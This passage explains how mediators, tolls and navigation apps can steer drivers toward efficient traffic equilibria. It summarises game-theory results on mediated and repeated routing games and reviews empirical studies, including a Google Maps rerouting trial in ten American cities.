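A mediator that chooses routes for drivers can remove the temptation to disobey. On the first pair of roads, it could randomly assign half the drivers to each road if everyone delegated, and send all its clients down the second road if anyone refused. Each driver would average 0.75 hours by delegating and spend an hour by refusing, so the rule is a mediated equilibrium. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, proves that mediators can achieve fair and efficient outcomes in a wide class of games, even if groups of players can leave together. It also examines how a mediator's power depends on its information.

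Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues study the same problem in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, with computing jobs and machines in place of drivers and roads. In one of their examples, translated into traffic, ten drivers choose between a slow road that always delays a driver by slightly more than 1 unit and a fast road that causes no delay unless all ten use it, when it delays each of them by 1. The fast road is always better for the individual, so all ten take it, and their total delay is 10. A mediator can cut the total to just over 1 by picking one driver at random for the slow road. If anyone refuses to let the mediator choose for them, it sends the other nine down the fast road, and the driver who refused is delayed by at least 1 instead of about 0.1 on average.

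When all vehicles are the same size, a mediator can minimise total travel time by choosing at random which ones take the worse road. When sizes differ, the best plan may send the same vehicle there every time. Suppose a car of size 1 and a lorry of size 2.41 share two roads. Travel time on the better road equals the total size of the vehicles on it, and travel time on the worse road is 3.83 times the total size of the vehicles there. If both take the better road, each has a travel time of 3.41. The best plan, weighting each vehicle's travel time by its size, sends the car to the worse road, where its travel time is 3.83, while the lorry's is 2.41. The car would be faster sharing the better road, so the mediator cannot get it to follow the plan. The best plan the mediator can carry out has a weighted total about 21% higher.

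Davis and colleagues prove that 21% is the largest such loss with two jobs when costs rise in proportion to the load. With more jobs, the mediator's cost is at most 2.618 times the optimum, but they don't know whether it can reach that limit. If costs can rise in other ways and the jobs differ in size, a mediator may do no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

Even with identical cars, a rule that punishes everyone when one driver refuses would fail in a city, because some driver will always refuse. Tolls don't have this problem. If the second road carries half the traffic and has a toll worth half an hour of drivers' time, both roads cost the same and nobody gains by switching. If the revenue is shared equally, every driver's cost is 0.75. But with a finite number of drivers, tolls can leave more than one equilibrium, some worse than others. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful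 Mediators* (2015) therefore adds a mediator that suggests routes, and proves that in large games this can bring traffic close to the optimum.

Geffner and colleagues rely on repetition instead. Several apps each split their traffic evenly and rotate their users between the two roads, so everyone averages 0.75 hours over time. If too many cars appear on the second road, each app temporarily switches to the advice that would be best for its own users in a one-day game, which makes that road more crowded. With five apps of equal size, the second road would then take 5/6 of an hour, and their formula sets eight days of this for each day of disobedience. A disobedient driver saves at most half an hour on the first day and then loses at least five minutes on each of the next eight.

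A single app that served everyone could not use this threat. Its best advice in a one-day game is still an even split, so a driver who always took the second road would keep getting through in 30 minutes. The app could threaten to send everyone down that road, but this would hurt all its users, and Geffner and colleagues exclude such punishments as implausible. With that restriction, they prove that no scheme can make obedience worthwhile if there are only one or two apps, or if one app controls more than half the traffic. The optimum is achievable if every app has less than a quarter. A large client share led a provider to advise cooperation in Shaki and colleagues' model, but here it removes the provider's means of enforcing that advice.

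The scheme seems more convincing when a large group of drivers disobeys than when one driver does, since one extra car on a busy road would go unnoticed. However, an app that tracks its users could identify that driver. In a second version of the scheme, drivers who disobey can make up for it by taking the slow road for several days.

### Steering real traffic

Models of real cities give different estimates of how much travel time routing for the common good could save. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, combined mobile-phone data with the road networks of five cities. They found that a central router could save significant travel time even if it gave only moderate weight to the common good. But *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics in which selfish and altruistic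 routing saved similar amounts of time compared with drivers' usual routes, which took up to 7% longer. If selfish routing is already almost as good, there is little reason to ask drivers to take slower routes for the benefit of others.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's six-month test of the idea in ten large American cities. Google chose about 100 frequently congested stretches of road in each city and changed Google Maps to favour alternatives with similar travel times and road types. The change altered recommendations for under 2% of observed trips.

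Google switched the whole city between the new and old routing on successive days instead of assigning individual trips at random. Drivers who keep their usual route also benefit when others leave it, and comparing rerouted trips with other trips would have hidden that benefit.

On the chosen stretches, speeds rose by around 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by around 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. A 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip entirely on affected roads. Arora and Kreidieh emphasise that people who don't use the app also benefit. In Atlanta, the new routing moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which got slightly busier.

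These gains are in speed on stretches of road, so they don't show whether the rerouted drivers arrived any sooner. Arora and Kreidieh report how many recommendations changed, but not how many drivers followed them. Compliance was probably not much of a problem, because the alternatives took about as long as the original routes. The trial is therefore good evidence that an app can slightly improve traffic with almost no delay for its users, but weak evidence that drivers would accept a clearly slower route.

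An app that asked for larger sacrifices would have to allow for drivers who ignore its advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) proposes learning from data how drivers respond to different recommendations and adjusting the advice accordingly. On the two roads, suppose the app has 80% of the drivers but only 60% of its users ever agree to take the slow road. It can still put half its users on that road each day by sending the compliant ones there five days out of six. Users still average 0.80 hours, but the compliant ones average 0.93 and the others 0.60. Learning which users comply would therefore give the app's operator a reason to keep sending them to the slow road.
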